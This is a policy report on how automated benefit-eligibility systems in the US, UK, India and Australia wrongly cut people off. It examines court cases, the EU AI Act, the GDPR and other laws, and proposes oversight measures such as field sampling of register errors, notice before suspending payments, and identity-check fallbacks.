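People who had to renew more often were more likely to lose their benefits. Even among those receiving all three benefits, enrolment fell most in cash aid and hardly at all in Medicaid, so the pattern was not due to cash aid serving needier people.

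The system also lost different people at different stages. New applicants for food aid in the affected counties were poorer than those elsewhere, so the extra trouble had mostly put off better-off people. But people who dropped out were also poorer than those who dropped out elsewhere, with incomes 7.9% lower, and were more likely to be disabled. These effects partly cancelled out, leaving recipients slightly poorer on average than before. An official who looked only at that average would have concluded that the system was targeting aid better.

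Indiana's system had some success by its own standards. The state's rate of overpayment in food aid fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and Wu and Meyer think some of the people the system deterred were ineligible. They still consider it a poor design because the wrongful losses fell mostly on needier people.

The study's results don't separate the effect of losing caseworkers from the effects of the overloaded phone lines and technical faults that came with it. They still show a weakness in the usual idea of human review. An official who checked one of these refusals against the file would have confirmed it, because the document really was missing. To correct the refusal, someone had to contact the client and get the document, and the new system didn't assign a caseworker to do that for a particular family. Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved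 eligibility decisions back to local offices. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

### What reaches the courts

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas examined 71 American court dockets (records of a case's filings and rulings) challenging algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. The errors arose when agencies turned law into computer logic, and came from flawed data, poor design choices or limits inherent in the system. Michigan's MiDAS had at least two of these faults because it worked from incomplete data and did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes.

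Court records are a good source on how systems fail, because litigation forces agencies to explain themselves. They can't show how often each kind of error occurs, since only a few of the people affected sue, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win. For the same reasons, the share of lawsuits that claimants win would be a poor guide to an ordinary claimant's chances.

A successful challenge doesn't always end the problem. *Victories Against AI*, a list of successes by lawyers for low-income people, describes how they defeated an algorithm that Arkansas used to cut home care for disabled and elderly people. The state then adopted another algorithm that cut a different group's care, and the lawyers sued again. In Indiana, the courts found that IBM had materially breached its contract with the state, but they ruled in favor of the state, not the people who had lost their benefits.

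### Why few people appeal

A low number of successful appeals does not show that a department's decisions are accurate, although departments sometimes cite it as evidence. Suppose a department refuses 5,000 people and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. A notice reaches 800 of those 1,000 people, and half of the 800 can tell from it what the department got wrong. Half of those 400 can find the evidence to prove the mistake, and half of those 200 have the time and energy to appeal. Even if all 100 win, appeals overturn only 2% of the department's refusals, although 20% were wrong.

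Those numbers are invented, and published appeal rates for automated systems are hard to find. The closest figure comes from Telangana, where only about a quarter of the households that lost ration cards applied for the court-ordered recheck.

Some people never receive a decision they could appeal. American states run online tools that tell people whether they are likely to qualify for benefits. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, tested Pennsylvania's tool by submitting realistic invented households and comparing its answers with the law. For subsidised child care, the tool rejected every household, though at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. A parent who believed the tool would not have applied, so the state would have had no refusal on record.

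People who do receive a notice often can't tell what they are supposed to disprove. Indiana's notices gave no details of the mistake, and Gilman reports that Michigan's were designed to get people to admit to fraud without meaning to. Gules-Guctas (2023), in *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, found that claimants often recognised an error because the decision contradicted their past experience. A disabled woman whose care drops to four hours a day after years of eight will know that something is wrong, but a first-time applicant has no past experience to compare with the decision.

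The evidence is often unavailable too. Companies claim their software is a trade secret, and agencies may not understand what they have bought. In Andhra Pradesh, farmers could not see the log of changes to their own land records. Gilman argues that a hearing is essentially useless while the system remains closed, because the claimant cannot challenge how the system reached its result and the judge cannot examine it.

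Appealing also takes time, and poor people usually have to live without the money while they wait. In January 2026 a New York court ruled that the state agency had broken mandatory time limits for benefits hearings, according to NCLEJ's *New Court Ruling is a Victory for People Who Receive SNAP* (2026), a statement from a legal organisation supporting the claimants. Magesh and colleagues cite 2017 figures showing that injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for their disability appeals, and that an estimated 7% died waiting.

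### Where a correction stops

Even a successful complaint has to reach someone who can remove the cause of the error. In most of the cases so far, four parties share responsibility, and each controls only part of the decision.

| Party | What it can correct | Why a correction often goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner, such as a land office | The original record | It acts on applications from individuals and has no power over benefits |
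| Matching agency, which links the registers | The match, the cut-off and the default rule | It doesn't own the records and seldom meets the people in them |
| Software supplier | The program | Its contract is with the agency, not the claimant |
| Front-line official | One person's decision | They cannot change the record, the match or the program |

Complaints normally arrive at the bottom of this table, but the mistake usually lies further up. Corrections therefore stop most often at the front-line official, who can see that something is wrong but can at best override the result for one person. In Kasimkota, officials could not override the results even for individual farmers who had lost their payments. In Arkansas, an identity-checking algorithm flagged tens of thousands of unemployment claims. *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks*, an account by lawyers who represented some of the claimants,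 reports that their clients proved their identity several times and still received no money.

A correction can also fail after the data owner has made it. In Haryana, the data owner corrected Ram Chander's entry, but the change did not reach the office that paid him, and nobody was responsible for checking that it had.

The matching agency is best placed to notice a pattern because it handles thousands of cases, while each official sees a few. But it can do so only if officials report their overrides and someone counts them. When HMRC dropped its early employment check, managers learned of the effect from callers, the press and MPs.

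The supplier may be the only party that can explain why the program linked two people, but a claimant has little power to make it do so. In the United States, the constitutional right to a fair procedure binds the government, not private companies, so claimants suing a supplier may first have to persuade a court that it was acting for the state. The agency can enforce its contract, as Indiana did against IBM, but it has a reason to do so only once the system's failures start losing it money or votes.

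## What the law requires of public bodies now

The European Union has the most detailed law on AI in welfare, the AI Act, but as of December 2026 its main duties do not yet apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and classes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits as "high-risk". High-risk systems are allowed, but are subject to duties on testing, data, human oversight and record-keeping. Some of these duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and others on the deployer, the body that uses it.

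The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 8 July the EU adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect days before that deadline. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for benefit systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus gave more time without fixing this.

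The rules generally don't apply to a system already in service when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities instead have a later deadline to comply, which the 2024 Act set at 2 August 2030. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank's timeline, still lists a separate date for them after the amendments. If the 2030 date still holds, a welfare agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

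### Which systems the Act covers

Having staff make the final decision does not exempt an AI system from the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that flags sickness benefit claims for a caseworker to investigate, which is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. AI that checks an application against other databases to decide eligibility is also high-risk.

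However, the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and leaves out land registration, so Greece's contract-checking tool seems to fall outside it, although the tool's mistakes could last for decades. The biometrics category also excludes checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those made by the fingerprint machines in Jharkhand.

Some tools that handle benefit claims are exempt because their task is narrow. The draft's examples include software that translates applications and a chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age. Under the draft, the chatbot is exempt because it only retrieves facts, which the caseworker must review. But a wrong birth date in the register is a common reason for losing a pension, and a caseworker who checks the chatbot's answer against the same register will not catch the error.

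### Why the data duty misses Kamala's 12 acres

Article 10, the Act's strictest data duty, covers the data that developers use to build and test a system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that these data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". If a system involves no training, the duty covers only the testing data.

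Under the Act, a person's entry in a live register is input data, for which the duty is much weaker. Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative", but only as far as it controls them. The article does not mention errors. Kamala's recorded landholding is relevant to a land limit, and one wrong entry does not make a register of millions unrepresentative. Her pension department also doesn't control the land register. If it used AI, it could comply with this duty and still stop her pension because of the wrong entry.

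Other articles might address the problem indirectly. A system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and the provider must tell the deployer about foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy. A careful provider would include bad land records. Testing data must also suit the place where the agency will use the system. But these articles don't specifically require testers to visit a field, and testers who checked results only against the register would count the 12 acres as correct.

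The Act's rules on human oversight are better aimed at bad models than at bad records. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the result, and the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules would help a clerk who knows something is wrong, but they do not provide a second source to check. The deployer also does not have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes, which is the evidence Green wants.

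The most promising duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the oversight arrangements and the complaint procedure. For a matching system, an accurate assessment would have to cover people whose records are poor. The body must update the assessment when circumstances change, which would include a change like HMRC's decision to move its employment check. It must send the results to a regulator but doesn't need the regulator's approval.

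Providers of benefit systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect a system before it goes live. Deployers must monitor the system, tell people that it is being used on them, and keep its logs for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Logs kept for only six months would have been gone long before Bismillah Bee's dispute over the car ended.

### Software that isn't AI in law

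Many of the systems that did the most harm would not be AI under the Act. Its definition covers a system that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and a recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give a database filter as an example of excluded software. Kamala's five-acre limit, HMRC's travel check and Robodebt's division by 26 would probably all fall outside the definition.

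The Act would cover a machine learning matcher like Telangana's. The Commission's draft also treats components that together influence a decision as one system, so a fixed rule attached to such a matcher could be covered too. An agency could still avoid the Act by buying simpler software, which isn't necessarily safer if it reads the same records.

The legal status of regression, the method behind most proxy means tests, is disputed. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Read broadly, this would exclude a European version of Kenya's premium formula. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that regression remains covered when an authority uses it to judge eligibility for benefits. This reading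 is more convincing, because a proxy means test derives its weights from data and then predicts something about a person, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Accuracy under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It covers personal data whether or not AI is involved, so it is the EU law that deals most directly with errors in a register. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organisations must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase wrong data without delay.

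The Court applied this duty to a public register in *Deldits* in March 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary had granted an Iranian refugee protection because of their transgender identity, on medical evidence that their gender identity was male, but then recorded them as female in the asylum register. The Court ruled that Hungary could not demand proof of surgery before correcting the entry. Agence Europe's *Rectification of gender identity data cannot be made conditional on proof* explains that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the authority collected the data. So a land record good enough to collect land tax may count as accurate for that purpose, even though it is a poor measure of wealth.

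Two other GDPR rights address problems that recur in these cases, but they help only after somebody has noticed a mistake. An organisation that corrects a record must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In Haryana, a similar rule would have obliged the family ID office to pass on Ram Chander's correction. A person who contests a record's accuracy can also ask the organisation to restrict use of the record while it checks, though there is an exception for important public interests.

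People should at least know that agencies are comparing their records. In the Bara case (2015), Romania's tax authority had passed self-employed people's income figures to the health insurance fund, which then billed them for arrears. The EU Court of Justice held that the authorities had to inform the people concerned about the transfer. The GDPR now makes an exception where a law expressly provides for the data sharing and contains suitable safeguards, as laws on welfare data matching may well do.

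### Automated decisions and explanations

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In SCHUFA (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score is itself such a decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a flag from a data-matching agency could be an automated decision if officials nearly always follow it, even though an official signs the letter. National law can weaken this protection by authorising automated decisions, as long as it includes safeguards.

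In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complicated formula is not enough, but it could be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. Kamala, for example, could be told that she would have kept her pension if her record had shown five acres or less. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's, whereas Telangana refused to release Posidex's code.

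### The United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on, for example, access to government benefits. Agencies had a year to either put in place testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained human oversight and a way to appeal for each high-impact system, or stop using it. The memorandum excludes software that follows only human-written rules. It also does not bind the states, which run Medicaid, food aid and unemployment benefits and were responsible for the Michigan, Indiana and Arkansas systems.

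The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is older but better suited to bad records. Under the Act, an agency generally may not cut a federal benefit because of a computer match until it has independently verified the result, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it, usually 30 days. This applies to simple rules as well as AI, and to state agencies that match against federal records. A similar law in India would have required someone to check the 12 acres first. But the Act doesn't cover matches between a state's own databases or checks of voter rolls. Agencies can also skip the verification for some data if an internal board has high confidence in them.

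The Constitution also offers some protection in state programmes. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before holding a hearing.

### Britain, India and Australia

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's rules on automated decisions but left in place the duty to keep data accurate. Fully automated decisions with serious effects are now generally lawful unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards come after the decision, when a payment may already have stopped. They also don't apply where a person was meaningfully involved in the decision,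 and HMRC would presumably argue that its temporary staff were.

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules, for example by holding too much in savings. An account could also appear to break the rules because it holds a relative's money. An independent reviewer must report on the use of this power. Few of the other laws require this kind of outside check.

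India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires an organisation to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use them for a decision affecting the person or pass them to another organisation. Both conditions would apply to Kamala's land record, but the rules published in November 2025 delayed the Act's main duties for 18 months, until May 2027.

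The central government can also exempt state bodies entirely on grounds such as security and public order. Even without an exemption, the state does not need people's consent to use official registers it has notified when providing benefits. The Act's right to correction covers data that people have consented to share, so a pensioner whose details came from another department's register may not have that right.

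In Australia, the Privacy Act requires agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use is accurate, up to date, complete and relevant. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, and the government consulted on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or help to make, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The rule covers any computer program, so it would include Robodebt's calculations, but these general disclosures would not have told people that their own debts were wrong.

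| Rule | Covers errors in live registers? | Notice before harm? | Independent audit? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Barely | Only that AI is in use | No, providers assess themselves | No, from December 2027 |
| EU GDPR | Yes, for personal data | No general warning before a decision | Not routinely, but regulators can investigate | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not directly, and only for AI | No, appeal afterwards | Only a reviewer within the agency | Yes, for federal agencies |
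| US Computer Matching Act | Yes, for matches using federal records | Yes | No, internal boards | Yes |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Yes, for personal data | No, safeguards follow the decision | Not routinely | Yes |
| UK benefit fraud Act | No | No general warning of a bank check | Yes, of the bank-checking power | In stages |
| India's data protection Act | Yes, unless the state body is exempt | No | Only for organisations the government designates | Main duties due in May 2027 |
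| Australia's Privacy Act | Yes, through "reasonable steps" | No, only a general privacy policy | Not routinely | Yes, with the new transparency rule from 10 December |

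## Oversight requirements that the evidence supports

Most of these laws either cover only AI or help people only after they have lost money. Evidence from registers, trials and inquiries supports eight requirements that would help earlier, though it is much stronger for some than for others. The requirements should apply to any software that acts on official records, whether or not it is AI.

### Measure the register's errors in the field

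To learn how many entries in a register are wrong before putting it to a new use, an agency has to draw a random sample and check each entry against the person or the land. The sample size it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the error rate it expects, e is the margin it will accept, and 1.96 is the value that makes 95 samples in 100 land within that margin. For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. The size of the register hardly matters, so 1,825 would do for a district or for the whole of India.

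An overall average can hide poor records for a minority, so the agency also needs a figure for each group. Splitting the 1,825 cases equally among four groups gives each group's figure a margin of error of about two percentage points. A rougher figure can still show that a group differs from the average. If 10% of the roughly 140 Northern Irish cases in HMRC's pilot had been ineligible, the margin of error would have been about five points, and the rate would still have been clearly below the pilot's overall 61%.

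Surveyors usually visit several households in each village to save on travel, and neighbours' records often share the same faults. With 20 households per village and a modest correlation of 0.05 between neighbours, the sample has to be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large as a simple random sample, or about 3,560 cases. People whom the surveyors can't find are a bigger problem. If they can't find 10% of the sample and 5% of the rest have wrong entries, the true error rate could be anything from 4.5% to 14.5%. Money is better spent on tracing those people than on a larger sample.

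If each visit takes half a day, 1,825 visits would keep four surveyors busy for a year. Measuring field boundaries would take longer. Governments can run such checks routinely, as they do for food aid in the United States. States review about 50,000 household files a year, and the federal agriculture department rechecks roughly half of those, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA*. States also sample refusals. The West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *March 2025 Report* (2025) lists 65 paid cases and 62 refused or ended ones for one month.

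Some records cannot be checked against an agreed truth, for example when two brothers both claim a field. Surveyors can count these records as disputed, and a pension department should trust them no more than it trusts wrong ones.

### Ask before stopping a payment

An agency should never stop a payment or remove a right solely because a record is missing or conflicts with another. It should first tell the person which record is the problem, give them time to answer, and keep paying in the meantime. Telangana instead cancelled ration cards first, and the Supreme Court of India ordered field checks afterwards in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022). Muralidharan and colleagues recommend deleting a ration card only after a field visit and at least 12 consecutive months in which nobody used the card after it was linked to an Aadhaar number.

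If the agency has to ask before stopping payments, ineligible people keep the money for longer, but this costs little compared with the savings. HMRC found about 9,300 ineligible families in its first rollout. If each had two children, slightly more than the average, another month of payments would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says it saved. By stopping payments at once, HMRC withheld about £2.8 million a month from the 14,400 eligible families. HMRC can also reclaim overpayments, though this is harder if the family has emigrated.

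Asking people for information works only if they respond. HMRC at first invited people in its pilot to telephone interviews, but few attended and it dropped the interviews, according to the National Audit Office. After the relaunch, it followed up its letters with calls and texts.

### How sure an agency should be before it suspends a payment

An agency may still want to stop some payments before the person replies. Let p be the chance that a claimant is ineligible, and count one wrong payment as one unit of harm. Suppose that wrongly stopping a payment does k units of harm. Stopping hurts only eligible people, so its expected harm is k × (1 − p). Continuing wastes money only on ineligible people, so its expected harm is p. Stopping does less harm when p is greater than k × (1 − p), which rearranges to

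p > k / (1 + k)

If the two mistakes are equally bad (k = 1), the agency should be more than 50% sure before stopping a payment. If wrongly stopping a payment is three times as bad (k = 3), it should be more than 75% sure.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule for decisions in which some mistakes do more harm than others. In one example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, which is acceptable because a wrong refusal mostly just annoys the customer. A wrong refusal does far more harm when the payment is for a family's food.

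The formula also gives the largest k at which stopping everyone's payments was the less harmful choice, which is the number of ineligible people in a flagged group divided by the number of eligible people. The Northern Irish and first-rollout figures come from Marks's September letter. The Haryana row is based on the assumption that every pension the state did not restore was rightly stopped.

| Flagged group | Ineligible | Eligible | Stopping at once does less harm only if k is below |
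|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC pilot | 2,245 | 1,411 | 1.6 |
| HMRC first rollout | 9,300 | 14,400 | 0.65 |
| First rollout, Northern Ireland only | 82 | 744 | 0.11 |
| Haryana old-age pensions, to August 2023 | 19,303 | 44,050 | 0.44 |

The pilot's results justify immediate suspension only if wrongly stopping a family's benefit is less than 1.6 times as bad as overpaying a family that has left.

Nobody can measure k exactly, and an official could fairly call any value arbitrary. Hammitt (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the weights that economists give to people on different incomes, which also rest on judgement. One common assumption is that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income. A pound taken from a household on a third of the typical income then counts as three, so k = 3. Back pay lowers k, and a missed rent payment raises it. An agency that doesn't choose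 a value still uses one implicitly. In Northern Ireland, HMRC acted as if overpaying a family were nine times as bad as wrongly cutting one off. If HMRC had to publish its k, people could argue about it before the letters went out.

Asking people first also gives the agency better evidence. Suppose that 10% of eligible people and 80% of ineligible people fail to answer a notice. In a group like the pilot's, 93% of those who don't answer would be ineligible, which passes the threshold even for k = 3. In a group like the Northern Irish one, only 47% would be, so the agency should phone or visit those who don't answer before stopping anything.

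*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Between them, the doctor should test. The same reasoning applies to benefit claims, where the test is to ask the claimant. Suppose that the effort and worry of answering an enquiry are equivalent to half a month's payment, and that asking ends a wrong claim 24 months earlier. Asking is then worthwhile if the probability p that the claim is wrong is above about 2% (p × 24 > 0.5). Below that, the agency should not ask.

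### Give people another way to prove who they are

Someone who fails an identity check should be able to collect the benefit on the same visit, by a method that doesn't depend on the technology that just failed. Muralidharan and colleagues mention a poor widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and couldn't recover her number because most of the procedures required a registered email address or phone. Jharkhand's text-message passwords also depended on having a phone.

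The requirement for a fallback has the strongest evidence, because the Jharkhand trial measured what happened to people without one. Andhra Pradesh's smartcards show that a system can allow generous exceptions and still be financially viable. In the job scheme, the time workers saved was worth about 260 million rupees, the system cost 240 million, and the fall in leakage was worth nine times that cost.

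A dishonest dealer could use the fallback to claim grain for customers who never came. The state can limit this by logging each use, phoning some of the customers named and visiting shops with unusually many exceptions. The possible loss to invented households is small in a place like Jharkhand, where invented households were far rarer than real ones without a linked number. The state also has to count grain handed out through the fallback as sold, or dealers will soon stop offering the fallback.

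### Test whether the data fit the new purpose

Before an agency reuses records as HMRC and Robodebt did, it should write down what the data record, for whom and over what period, and list the honest situations that would produce the same entry as a dishonest one. It should then test the method on cases with known answers. Australia's welfare department could have spent a few weeks averaging the yearly income of a thousand people with full sets of payslips and counting the false debts that resulted.

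Officials already write many assessments, and another could become a formality. HMRC's equality assessment predicted that the checks would put a "small additional administrational burden" on eligible claimants and affect less than 1% of recipients. The second prediction was correct. The 14,400 eligible families whose payments stopped were 0.2% of all families on Child Benefit, but they were 61% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended. A useful assessment has to state the share of flags expected to be wrong, and someone outside the project has to be able to reject the assessment.

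Such tests sometimes give a negative result. HMRC has looked at border entry data, tax returns, DWP records and credit reference data as further evidence of where people live. Most of that work is still exploratory, and HMRC has not yet found another source that reliably improves its judgement.

### Start small and stop when the results are bad

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of its rollout, then more than 21,000 in the next six. If it had waited for the outcomes of the first 2,000, it would have learned of the problem after wrongly suspending payments to about 1,200 families, not 14,400. Stopping late still helped, because about 14,700 more matched claimants were due for enquiries.

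The agency needs to choose its stopping rule in advance and base it on a reliable measure. Calls from the public did not give a clear warning. Staff handled calls equal to 10% of open enquiries in the week of 11 August 2025, and only 13% in mid-October, when the problem was plainly visible. The share of closed cases found ineligible is also misleading, because eligible people reply first. A better measure is the share of all opened cases that staff have cleared, since it can hardly fall as more replies arrive. The pilot had cleared 39%, so HMRC could have decided to stop once it had cleared 45% of any batch.

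After the relaunch, HMRC at first capped the number of new cases, but it expanded well before it knew most of the results. By late July 2026, it had closed only about one in six of the cases it had opened. Expanding this early is less dangerous than it was in 2025, because payments now continue while people respond.

A change in who gets flagged, who does the checks or what happens to a flagged person should need fresh approval. The National Audit Office has found that public bodies can already take years to agree to share data, so more approvals could discourage useful projects. But it would have taken little time to hold a second meeting, with an outsider present, to review the changes HMRC made after its pilot. The board that approved the data sharing now asks public bodies once a year to declare any changes. An annual declaration would have been too late for HMRC, whose rollout started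 and stopped within three months.

Requiring approval for changes won't catch accidental ones. HMRC didn't notice that its search covered five years instead of one, because the share of claimants it matched looked about the same as in the pilot. An automatic check that every travel date fell within the approved period would have caught the error.

### Publish exclusion errors beside savings

Governments count the money they save by removing people from benefit programmes but seldom count how many of those people were eligible. Muralidharan and colleagues cite an official claim that India saved $2.1 billion in food subsidies by removing 23 million duplicates. Without a survey of the people removed, nobody knows how many were genuine beneficiaries. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has told Parliament that it holds no data on ration cards that states cancelled as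 a result of electronic identity checks.

American food aid comes closest to publishing error rates for both payments and refusals. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Federal Fiscal Year (FFY) 24 FoodShare Quality Control Data* (2025) shows that in fiscal year 2024, 10.93% of the national total was paid in error, and 43.81% of refusals, terminations and suspensions had something wrong with them. For the second figure, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service counts a case as wrong if the decision, procedure, notice or timing was at fault. The estimate that 44% of food aid refusals are incorrect probably comes from this measure, and if so it overstates how many eligible people lose out. A better measure would count wrong decisions separately.

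Publication has not been enough to bring the errors down, and the rate rose from 23% in 2016 to 45% in 2023. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, blames the incentives, since states pay a penalty for high payment error rates but none for wrongly refusing people. The incentive is getting stronger, because USDA (2026) put the 2025 payment error rate at 10.62%, far above the 6% threshold set by Congress.

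FRAC links the pressure to falling caseloads, including a 50% drop in Arizona between January 2025 and February 2026. The evidence for that link is mixed. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives a 2024 rate of 82.30% for Georgia, which also lost more than half a million recipients, but only 28.85% for Arizona. Either Arizona's decisions got much worse after 2024 or something else caused the drop.

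A state can have relatively low rates of both kinds of error. Wisconsin's payment error rate was 4.47% and its error rate for refusals was 18.14%, each less than half the national rate.

The phone surveys that Muralidharan and colleagues recommend would be a cheap way to measure exclusion. When the researchers tried them in Telangana, the service improved significantly. Ministers already publish savings estimates that are just as uncertain as an estimate of wrongful exclusion would be, so uncertainty would be a weak reason for them not to publish one.

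### Send corrections to every copy

When an office corrects a record, the correction should reach the original register and every office that holds a copy, and the person should get confirmation from the office that pays them. People should also be able to see when an entry about them changed, its previous contents and which office changed it. The farmers of Chatterjeepuram had to rely on an old printout to show that they had ever been in the register.

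The evidence for this requirement is nearly all case reports, such as Ram Chander's, and nobody has counted how often corrections get lost. The main burden is keeping a list of which offices hold copies, and many governments don't have one. The sending office could build that list as it shares data, by refusing to give a register to anyone who can't accept corrections to it.

Automatic updates would also spread bad changes faster. An automatic link would have carried the tampered entries in Haryana's family IDs into other databases overnight. That is a good reason for the receiving office to apply a change at once if it would restore someone's benefit, but only flag it and notify the person if it would reduce the benefit. If two people dispute an entry, every copy should carry a note of the dispute.

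### Name one official and let auditors in

No senior official was in charge of HMRC's travel data scheme, and HMRC told the auditors that staff had "felt empowered" to change it at a working level. One named official should be responsible for the whole chain, from the source data to the stopped payment. Green's warning about human reviewers applies here too, since an official who gets the blame without any power is a scapegoat. The official therefore needs the power to switch the system off, to change the default rule and, under a written agreement with whoever owns the records, to have disputed records checked, as was needed in Kamala's case.

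Auditors need access to the code, cut-offs, error logs and data, and they need to be able to test the system with invented records. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues that buying these systems from private companies makes it harder for outsiders to examine them, and that the companies and officials responsible then escape accountability. Audits can protect the trade secrets that suppliers will invoke, because auditors can keep the code confidential and tests with invented records don't require publishing it. Some suppliers may charge more or decline to bid if access is a condition of the contract, but a government has far more bargaining power before it signs than after.

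### Which requirements have the best evidence

| Requirement, strongest evidence first | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback for failed identity checks | Randomised trial in Jharkhand | Nobody randomised the fallback |
| Ask before stopping a payment | Authorities that treated the same voter flags differently; HMRC's results | Few cases, none randomised |
| Publish exclusion errors | Jharkhand surveys that found lost rations inside apparent savings; phone checks in Telangana | American errors rose despite publication |
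| Measure errors in the field | Standard sampling theory; studies of linkage errors by group | No comparison of agencies that did and didn't sample |
| Staged rollout and fresh approval | HMRC's two rollouts; Andhra Pradesh's slow start | Other things differed too |
| Written test of the new purpose | Robodebt and HMRC | Judged with hindsight |
| Corrections reach every copy | Case reports from India | Nobody has counted the failures |
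| Named official and auditor access | Findings that only official inquiries could obtain | No test of whether a named official prevents errors |

The lower rows rank low mainly because nobody has measured them. If an agency can afford only part of the list, it should begin with notice and a fallback, which limit the damage even when the agency doesn't yet know how bad its records are.

### When not to automate

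Software sometimes can't solve an agency's problem, as when Jharkhand used fingerprint checks against dealers who handed out short rations. Such checks suit schemes with many fake accounts. Prabhat Barnwal's study of India's cooking gas subsidy, described by Muralidharan and colleagues, found that household purchases of subsidised gas fell by 11% to 14% when payment began to depend on Aadhaar, and recovered when the government dropped the rule. The fall was concentrated among the largest buyers, which suggests that much of the gas had been going to the black market.

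In other schemes, it hardly matters if the wrong person turns up. At least five national schemes in India require Aadhaar for services such as coaching classes or farming advice, where an extra person doesn't reduce what the others receive, so an attendance register would be enough.

An agency should also leave a decision to people if its field sample shows that flags in some group would stay below the threshold even after it had asked, though it may not have to give up the whole system. HMRC now leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, and it began including other Northern Irish travellers again once their results matched the rest of the country's. Software should not make a change that a later correction can't undo, such as transferring land to a new owner who may sell it the next day.

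The most serious objection to these requirements is that existing methods already exclude people. In a large Indian survey in 2019, 1.5% of respondents reported losing food rations because of Aadhaar problems and 3.2% for other reasons. For pensions the figures were 0.5% and 5.7%, and for the job guarantee 1% and 31%. Officials with paper files were evidently excluding many people without biometric checks. An agency that spends a year checking its register may leave those people waiting for a system that would have found them.

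The agency can reduce the delay by sampling the old method's decisions at the same time as the register. If officials wrongly refuse 12% of eligible people and the software would refuse 5%, then in every month of delay officials wrongly refuse seven more people per hundred eligible than the software would. In that case the agency should start using the software soon, even with known faults.

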